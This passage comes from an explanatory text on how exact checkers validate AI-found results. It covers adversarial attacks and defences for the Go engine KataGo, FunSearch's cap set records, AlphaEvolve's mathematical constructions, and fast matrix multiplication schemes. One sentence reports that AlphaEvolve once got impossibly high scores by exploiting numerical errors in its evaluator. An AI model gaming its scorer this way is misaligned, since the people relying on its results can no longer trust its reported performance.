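Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, a level comparable to a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker secured a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. A human would regard those stones as dead. KataGo evidently treated the game as over and passed, and the attacker passed too. The game was then scored under Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go that has no step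 for agreeing on dead stones. KataGo lost because it got no points for an area with enemy stones in it.

Some people objected that this was not a real win. They argued that KataGo had learned, or been configured, to play as humans do, and that a person in its position might well pass because the game is already won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under the rules it was both trained and configured to use. KataGo trained on randomly varied rules and received the current rules as an input to its network, so it should have been able to adapt. This version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in training as any other, though KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that it made up only a few per cent of training at first, rising to perhaps 10 or 20%.

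Both sides have a point, because they are applying different rules. Under the written rules the win is valid, and the scoring program made no error. Under the rules people use across a board, KataGo would have won. Differences between rule sets can matter in ordinary play too. In one 7-by-7 position in KataGo Books, two moves are equally good for Black under Japanese rules, but one of them fails under Chinese rules. In the terms of the argument from an exact check, soundness held and the dispute is over fit. The win is not evidence of skill at Go, since the attacker loses to human amateurs.

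Wang and colleagues then removed the loophole by barring KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside territory that would stay safe even if it never moved there again. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a new attacker against it, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and found a weakness that does not depend on the scoring convention.

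The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In a game annotated on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, its predicted chance of winning fluctuates and is still 91% at move 248, but it loses the group at move 273. This attacker also loses to amateurs.

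One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others have used the attack against the engines ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Engines can share a blind spot, so agreement between them, including on move 37, is weaker evidence than it looks.

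### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick, known as the cyclic attack, was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, taking none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only a little search. After further training, the attacker began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo after it had trained further on cyclic-attack positions. They also built their own defence over nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo.

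The table gives attackers' win rates from the two papers. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing restricted | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, unmodified | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
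| December 2023, with more such training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more again | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of the 50 games it played with 10 million visits per move, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In a different attack, called the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal.

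Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against new ones, most of which were further variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to handle. To test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues also trained an engine with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat it too.

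Researchers now suspect that self-play is the source of KataGo's misjudgements. An engine whose only opponent evaluates positions exactly as it does may never explore the positions it misjudges. Every training game received a correct score under the rules, but those scores could improve KataGo's judgement only of the kinds of position that its games reached.

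## Cap sets and other constructions found by evolving programs

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but not how good any single move was. Mathematical constructions are an easier case because the verifier can examine the object that mathematicians want. A well-studied example is the cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line.

Each point is a list of n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three distinct points form a line when they sum to zero in every coordinate, which happens exactly when the three digits in each coordinate are all equal or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension n.

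### Checking a cap set

In dimension 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Any two points determine the third point on their line, because the three must sum to zero, so there are six pairs to check.

| Pair | Third point on the line |
|---|---|
| 00, 01 | 02 |
| 00, 10 | 20 |
| 00, 11 | 22 |
| 01, 10 | 22 |
| 01, 11 | 21 |
| 10, 11 | 12 |

Every third point contains a 2 and none of the four chosen points does, so the set contains no line.

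The same check works for 512 points in dimension 8. They form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and for each pair a program computes the third point and checks that it is not in the set. This verifier is sound and complete because a set contains a line exactly when the third point for some pair is also in the set. The arithmetic uses only small whole numbers, so there is no rounding, and the check takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

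Finding such a set is much harder. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) estimate the size of the search space in dimension 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, roughly the number of ways to choose 512 points out of 6,561.

The check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that 512 is the maximum. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. For dimension 8, *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) cites a computer search that proved an upper bound of 771.

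### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which searches for programs that generate cap sets instead of searching for the points directly. People write a fixed program, called the skeleton, and FunSearch evolves one short function inside it. For cap sets, that function is the priority function, which gives each point a number. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority, skipping any point that would complete a line.

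The first priority function gave every point the same number. Suppose that ties go to whichever point comes first in numerical order. In dimension 2 the skeleton then takes 00 and 01, skips 02, takes 10 and 11, and skips everything else, which produces the four-point set above. In dimension 8 it produces the 256 points that contain no 2. Anything larger needs a better priority function, and FunSearch looks for one in a loop:

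1. It picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third version that has no body yet.
3. A language model called Codey writes the body.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or return invalid output, and scores the others by the size of the cap set.
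5. The scored program goes into the database.

The results took on the order of a million samples from the model. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those with the best program from a surviving population.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that Codey used much context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. That is enough because the skeleton never adds a point that completes a line, so even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

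### The cap set records

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large. The winning function was short enough to read. The priority it gave a point depended partly on whether the point had the same digit at positions equally far from its two ends. The researchers simplified the code into an explicit construction that they could write down by hand. This construction resembled the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in dimension 6, with 112 points.

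The record of 512 still stood in November 2026, according to a table in Holden's *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (2026). Holden also derives this number using a "reflection lift", which starts with a cap set of s points that stays the same when two chosen coordinates change sign. If c of those points have zeros in both coordinates, the lift produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points in a space with two more dimensions. For the Hill cap, s = 112 and c = 16, so the lift gives 4 × 128 = 512 points in dimension 8. An invertible linear map carries these points exactly onto the FunSearch set, and Holden confirms this in software by applying FunSearch's published rule to all 6,561 points. Because Holden proves that the lift always produces a cap set, the match also verifies the 2023 result without running DeepMind's evolved code.

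The lift turns an older 236-point set in dimension 7 into a 1,104-point set in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. The new set has three layers of 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers are copies of the FunSearch set. A different construction raised the record in dimension 11 from 5,504 to 5,744. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, code and drafting. Holden proved both results and also used a program to check the pairs.

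All these records depend on structure. *The Endless Exam* (2026) reports a test in which ten minutes of ordinary search in dimension 10 found a cap set of 1,202 points. Combining known cap sets from dimensions 6 and 4 gives one of 112 × 20 = 2,240 points without any search.

### The capacity bound

FunSearch's other cap set result concerns the capacity C, the value that c_n^(1/n) approaches as n grows, where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n. Joining every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so any example yields a lower bound on C. The Hill cap gives 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196. The record 512-point set in dimension 8 gives only 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, so it did not improve the bound.

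Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that no fixed cap set can reach the best growth rate through such products alone. The better bounds come from combining several small cap sets according to an admissible set, which is a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same number of non-zero digits. No two lists have their non-zero digits in exactly the same positions, and any three lists must have a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. A program can also check these conditions exactly.

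FunSearch first found an admissible set with lists of length 12, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made much longer lists feasible. The restricted search produced a set of 237,984 lists of length 24, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

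Romera-Paredes and colleagues called this the largest improvement in 20 years. The table lists it with the earlier and later bounds. The early figures come from *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), which introduced the third bound. *X-evolve* (2025) describes a later search with language models. Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) gives the current record and mentions an announcement by Eric Naslund in September 2026.

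| Year | Origin of the bound | Capacity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Calderbank and Fishburn | 2.2101 |
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 |
| 2022 | *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* | 2.2180 |
| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 |
| 2025 | *X-evolve* | 2.2203 |
| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 |

Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by about 0.009, four times FunSearch's own improvement on the previous bound. X-evolve had continued FunSearch's approach with still longer lists and gained only 0.0001. Lu instead builds a recursive construction from a family of 352 sets published in 1997, and a finite enumeration with exact integer comparisons certifies the bound. The best upper bound on the capacity is about 2.755, which still leaves a large gap.

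FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. On test data with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 3.79% for the common "best fit" rule. Counting bins is exact, but unlike a cap set, which is valid forever, the packing rule is better than best fit only on data similar to the test data.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

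AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, appeared in May 2025. It keeps FunSearch's loop of rewriting and scoring programs, but evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines instead of a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Its evaluations can take hours, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. It also does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) finds the reduction in samples remarkable and unexpected, but he is doubtful about much else that DeepMind announced.

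In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a construction, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each of these search heuristics gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and is scored by the best one it finds. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Heuristics that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later.

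In the more ambitious generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a single program that gives a good construction for every size n. The evaluator runs each program on a range of sizes and combines the scores. The hope is that AlphaEvolve will find a pattern in the small cases. Georgiev and colleagues found that it was more likely to find a general idea when they gave it less data, showing it only the best solutions for small n.

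### Results on 67 problems

In their November 2025 study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues documented the cases where AlphaEvolve fell short as well as the many it matched and the several it improved. A bare count would not mean much, because one problem may ask for bounds in many dimensions, and some of the bounds it matched are already known to be optimal. These are some of the improvements:

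| Problem | Previous bound | AlphaEvolve's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation constant related to Sidon sets (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| The same constant when functions may be negative (lower is better) | 1.45810 | 1.4557 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Kissing number in dimension 11 (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |

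A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is one for n = 6. Its score is the square of its size divided by n, here 16/6 ≈ 2.67, and lower is better. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover every difference up to 6,166. Checking a difference base only requires listing its differences. AlphaEvolve failed to beat the record on its own but succeeded after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

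The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. To guide the search, the evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped, so a perfect arrangement would score zero. It used rounded decimal numbers, so the score alone could not prove that an arrangement was valid. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, however, the researchers could use simple mathematical results to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

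Some of the failures show how much depended on the user. A Nikodym set contains, for every point x, a line through x, with the possible exception of x itself. In certain finite planes with q² points, mathematicians knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it eventually matched the known result. Another problem was to overlap thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve beat the standard construction for particular numbers of triangles, but its first general formulas were worse than that construction when there were many triangles.

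In an early attempt at a further autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration.

### From a pattern to a proof

A finite-field Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. Mathematicians try to make these sets as small as possible. For any particular prime, a program can count the points and check every direction. But mathematicians want a construction that works for infinitely many primes, and checking primes one at a time cannot establish that.

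Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with

(1/4)p³ + (7/8)p² − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The leading terms were already known, and the improvement is in the smaller ones.

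AlphaEvolve supplied only the program. The researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, then turned Deep Think's argument into a complete Lean proof. This step worked because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

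In four dimensions the last two checks were unavailable. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was only an estimate, with an error term of order p^(3/2), rather than an exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The researchers checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand. The results are new in their lower-order terms, but they depend on human checking, which missed the flaw in Dean's proof of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. An exact evaluator had scored the constructions in all three cases, but a program verified the general claim only in three dimensions.

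The researchers found that, after simple changes of variable, the four-dimensional construction matched the best one in the literature everywhere except in a three-dimensional subspace. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that earlier construction. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and added a probabilistic argument. This gave a better construction than AlphaEvolve's, and Terence Tao wrote it up in a separate paper.

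### How much the finds matter

Davis's doubts date from June 2025, before the 67-problem study, and concern an earlier set of more than 50 problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had rediscovered the best known solution for about 75% of those problems and improved on it for 20%. Davis doubts the value of the improved constructions but does not dispute that they are valid. Davis is not a mathematician and admits to being unable to judge their value. One extra sphere in dimension 11 closes 0.36% of the gap between the old lower bound of 592 and the upper bound of 868. Davis thought the two papers that had reached 592 were more interesting, because one came from a study of symmetry and the other from better optimization methods, and either could lead to further results.

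Mikhail Ganzhinov, who wrote the paper on symmetry, has since given that view some support. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he calls the bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" and expects it to rise well beyond 600. Other AlphaEvolve records were soon beaten. One concerned how much larger a set of differences can be than a set of sums. AlphaEvolve raised an exponent in that problem from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and a paper posted the same month raised it to 1.17305.

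Davis also complained that DeepMind had published only the 13 problems with improvements, and had not disclosed how much human time and computation they took. The later study addresses much of this by including the failures and reporting that preparing a problem took no more than a few hours on average. For one autocorrelation problem, beating the published bound cost a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* provides the prompts and verification code, so outsiders can rerun the checks, but it does not include AlphaEvolve itself.

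Georgiev and colleagues reach an assessment close to Davis's. They write that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to assemble from standard ideas. They consider it the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. This seems a fair description of the Kakeya sets and the difference bases. The results still have value, because a few hours of preparation per problem lets mathematicians try dozens of problems that would each have taken an expert weeks.

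A small construction can also yield a general result when combined with an existing theorem. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* gives an example from MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. AlphaEvolve found a gadget, a small network that translates another hard problem into MAX-4-CUT. It has 19 nodes, and some connections weigh 1,429 times as much as others. The gadget implies that even getting within a factor of 0.987 of the best division is NP-hard, improving on the previous figure of 0.9883.

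Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, lists improved lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem and for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can be before certain patterns become unavoidable. It also says the system helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. Tao, who worked on some of these, values the system mainly for quickly testing whether a conjectured inequality has a counterexample, which makes it easier to find a rigorous proof. In August 2026 researchers used AlphaEvolve to lower an upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Within two months an unreleased OpenAI model had lowered it to 9/4, according to the catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026).

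The limit that Georgiev and colleagues describe therefore applies to AlphaEvolve, not to AI in general. Their 67 problems included Sidorenko's conjecture, which says that among networks with a given density of connections, random ones contain the fewest copies of any two-sided pattern. The conjecture was still open after their study, but the OpenAI catalogue lists counterexamples to it.

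## Matrix multiplication and other algorithms checked as identities

A cap set is a single finite object, so a program can check all of it. An algorithm has to work on every input, and there are usually far too many inputs to try. But some algorithms for multiplying matrices amount to algebraic identities, which a program can confirm for all inputs at once by comparing coefficients.

### Why one multiplication matters

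A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, one pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For 2-by-2 matrices, the top left entry of the product C is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁.

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

The saving is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. Suppose A and B have 1,024 rows and columns. Each can be cut into four blocks of 512 by 512, and Strassen's formulas then multiply A and B with seven block products instead of eight. Each of those seven products can be computed the same way, using smaller blocks. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the total is 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

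A scheme that multiplies k-by-k matrices with R multiplications gives an algorithm for n-by-n matrices whose number of operations grows like n to the power log R / log k. For 2-by-2 matrices, eight multiplications give an exponent of 3, and seven give 2.807.

A scheme can be applied recursively to matrix blocks only if it never swaps the order of two factors, because ab = ba holds for numbers but generally not for matrices.

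### Strassen's seven products

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write Strassen's products as follows:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of C are then sums and differences of these:

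c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆

c₁₂ = p₂ + p₁

c₂₁ = p₆ + p₃

c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

To check the formula for c₁₁, multiply out its four parts.

| Part | Expansion |
|---|---|
| p₅ | a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂ |
| p₄ | a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂ |
| −p₂ | −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂ |
| p₆ | a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁ |

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, as required. In every term the a comes before the b, so the calculation also holds when the entries are matrix blocks. The other three entries can be checked the same way.

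### The general check

A three-way array T, a table with three indices, records the whole problem. The first index picks an entry of A, the second an entry of B and the third an entry of C. The array holds a 1 at that position if the product of the entries from A and B is a term in the sum for the entry of C, and a 0 otherwise. For 2-by-2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions, eight of which hold a 1.

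Each multiplication in a scheme also corresponds to an array. Let u be the list of coefficients that the multiplication gives to the entries of A, v the same list for B, and w the list of coefficients with which the product enters C. The array then has the number u(i)v(j)w(k) in place (i, j, k). Mathematicians call an array of this simple form "rank one". A scheme with R multiplications is correct exactly when

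T(i, j, k) = u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k)

in every place.

This check is sound, because if all the coefficients agree, the two sides agree for every pair of matrices. It is also complete, because if the coefficients differ in any place, setting the corresponding entries of A and B to 1 and all others to 0 produces a wrong answer. For 4-by-4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 places to compare, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

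As with cap sets, the check does not show that a scheme is the best possible. The smallest number of multiplications needed is unknown even for 3-by-3 matrices, for which the best known scheme uses 23.

### AlphaTensor's game

In October 2022, Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which turned the search for such a sum into a single-player game. The player starts with the array T and tries to reduce it to zeros. On each move, the player chooses lists u, v and w and subtracts the corresponding simple array. The player loses one point per move, so the best score comes from the fewest multiplications. A player who runs out of moves receives an extra penalty, based on an upper estimate of how many more moves the remaining array would need.

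The ordinary method for 2-by-2 matrices removes one of the eight 1s per move and scores −8. Strassen's scheme scores −7, but a move in it can increase the number of non-zero places. For example, the array for p₅ has eight 1s, only two of which coincide with 1s in T. Subtracting it first leaves six 1s and six −1s, so the number of non-zero places rises from eight to twelve even though only six moves remain. A program that always cleared as many places as possible would miss this move.

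AlphaTensor chose moves with a neural network and a tree search, much as AlphaGo did. For 4-by-4 matrices, the three lists that make up a move have 48 coefficients in all, each a whole number from −2 to 2. This allows 5⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10³³, choices per move, compared with about 250 in Go. A finished game is much better evidence than a win at Go, because there is no opponent who might have blundered and the list of moves is a certificate that anyone can check by adding up the moves.

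AlphaTensor's best-known result was a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Using Strassen's scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The 47-multiplication scheme does not work for ordinary numbers, because the two sides of its identity may differ by an even number, which counts as zero modulo 2. Google DeepMind later acknowledged that, for 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor reduced the count only in arithmetic modulo 2. It reduced the count for some other sizes in ordinary arithmetic, such as from 80 to 76 for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 one.

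Other researchers soon beat some of these results. AlphaTensor had lowered the number of multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a scheme with 95. By May 2025 the record for 5-by-5 matrices was 93. Davis writes that AlphaTensor was, by DeepMind's own admission, a dead end, because its developers could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

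### Forty-eight multiplications

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in 2025 with AlphaEvolve. It gave the system a standard numerical program that starts from random lists u, v and w and gradually adjusts them to reduce the difference between the two sides of the identity. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program, and its evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications it achieved and by how many of its random starts reached that number.

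A numerical search of this kind ends with coefficients such as 0.4999998, which satisfy the identity only approximately. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so that a computer could test the identity exactly. Rounding usually ruins an approximate solution unless it is already close to an exact one, so the researchers asked in the prompt for coefficients close to whole numbers. One evolved program penalized coefficients far from a multiple of 0.5 and increased the penalty during the run. It also added random noise to help the search escape poor solutions.

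AlphaEvolve improved the record for the fewest multiplications needed in a known scheme for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. For a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 one, for example, it reduced the count from 66 to 63. For two 4-by-4 matrices, it found a scheme with 48 multiplications. Nobody at DeepMind had known of a scheme with fewer than 49 that worked outside special arithmetic such as modulo 2.

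The scheme used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Davis objected that a complex multiplication costs three real ones, so for matrices of real numbers the true count would be somewhere between 50 and 144. Within weeks, Dumas and colleagues had removed the complex numbers. They used the fact that if U, V and W are invertible matrices, then

(UAV)(V⁻¹BW) = U(AB)W.

One can therefore apply a scheme to UAV and V⁻¹BW, then remove U and W from the result. Building these changes into the coefficients gives a different scheme with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found U, V and W that turned every coefficient into an ordinary fraction. Their version works wherever division by 2 is possible, so it does not work modulo 2.

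A similar 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers was reportedly announced before AlphaEvolve's. Unlike AlphaEvolve's, it cannot be rewritten without complex numbers, but it still weakens DeepMind's claim to have been first. The array check could not have settled who was first, because it establishes only that a scheme is valid.

### The older scheme with 46

A different objection was that Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970. His method builds on a trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

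a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

This uses three multiplications in place of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row of A and b₁b₂ only on the column of B, so one can compute each of them once and reuse it. For 4-by-4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of C needs two new products, for a total of 32. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48. Waksman reduced this to 46.

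Multiplying out the right-hand side produces b₂a₂ where the left has a₂b₂, and b₂b₁ where cancellation needs b₁b₂. The formula therefore holds for numbers but fails for blocks. Google DeepMind replies that schemes like this do not correspond to sums for the array T and cannot be used recursively. Waksman's method could still be used in the last round of a recursion, when the blocks have shrunk to numbers, but that changes only the constant factor, not the exponent.

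Both schemes are correct, so the disagreement is about which condition a scheme had to meet. Using 48 multiplications was a record for schemes that work on blocks, which is the condition the array check tests, but not for schemes that only need to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of numbers.

### Current records

In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Dumas and colleagues still list 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices in general and 47 modulo 2. Other methods give much better exponents, but they start from far larger arrays and do not reduce to a small scheme like Strassen's.

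| Method | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rows times columns | 8 for 2 by 2 | 3 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 7 for 2 by 2, so 49 for 4 by 4 | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022, modulo 2 only | 47 for 4 by 4 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 for 4 by 4 | 2.792 |
| Best upper bound in August 2026 | – | 2.3712 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | – | 2.25 |

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, so the last figure cannot be improved. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 4 this gives only 12, which leaves open whether 48 is optimal. The new bound is stronger than an older one of about 2.5n² only when n exceeds 625.

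A finite table of coefficients cannot establish a claim about every possible algorithm, so OpenAI's result that the matrix multiplication exponent ω equals 9/4 needed a proof. OpenAI proved it in Lean for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. The written proof also allows division, though Strassen had shown in 1973 that division does not affect the exponent over infinite fields, such as the real numbers. Several mathematicians have independently proved the upper bound of 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the Lean code for a central ingredient of the lower bound, which concerns networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, and two separately written checkers accepted it.

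### What the count leaves out

The number of multiplications is only a proxy for the speed of matrix multiplication, partly because it omits additions. Strassen's formulas use 18 additions and subtractions, while the ordinary method uses four. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices of numbers therefore takes 25 operations in total with Strassen's formulas, compared with 12 using the ordinary method.

Strassen's scheme saves one block multiplication but needs 14 extra block additions. Multiplying two m-by-m blocks in the ordinary way takes 2m³ − m² operations, and adding them takes m². The scheme therefore needs fewer operations overall only if 2m³ − m² is greater than 14m², which is true when the blocks are at least 8 by 8.

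Reducing the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices from 49 to 48 lowers the total operation count only for large matrices. Strassen's scheme, applied recursively down to single numbers, takes about 7n^2.807 arithmetic operations in total for n×n matrices. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives about 8.2n^2.792 for one version of the 48-multiplication scheme, which is smaller only when n is above roughly 38,000. Better arrangements of the additions exist for both schemes and would change this threshold, but one can't tell from the multiplication counts alone that a threshold exists.

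How long an addition takes relative to a multiplication also depends on the kind of number. *Acceleration of complex matrix multiplication using arbitrary precision floating-point arithmetic* (2023) compares two ways to multiply complex numbers, one of which uses one fewer multiplication but three more additions. At very high precision, multiplications are slow enough that this method is faster. The number of multiplications is therefore a better proxy for running time in high-precision arithmetic than in ordinary arithmetic.

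Memory traffic is missing too. Adding two blocks means reading both from memory and writing a third, with only one operation per entry, so the processor may spend much of its time waiting for data.

The check also ignores rounding error, which, unlike the earlier omissions, can make the answer wrong. Computers usually store real numbers to about 16 significant digits. Suppose a₁₁ = b₁₁ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10¹⁷, with every other entry zero. The true value of c₁₁ is 1. In Strassen's scheme, p₅ is 1 + 10¹⁷, which the computer rounds to 10¹⁷. It then subtracts p₂, which is also 10¹⁷, and gets 0. The ordinary method gets 1. The identity is correct for exact numbers, but rounded arithmetic does not follow all the laws of algebra that the check assumes.

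Two schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ in accuracy. Dumas and colleagues changed U, V and W again and found a 48-multiplication scheme for which one standard bound on the error grows like n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version. It was also more accurate than earlier fast schemes on random matrices. However, it uses more additions, which raised the total to about 9.9n^2.792 operations, and Strassen's scheme still has a slightly better bound by another standard measure of error.

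### Faster Fourier transforms

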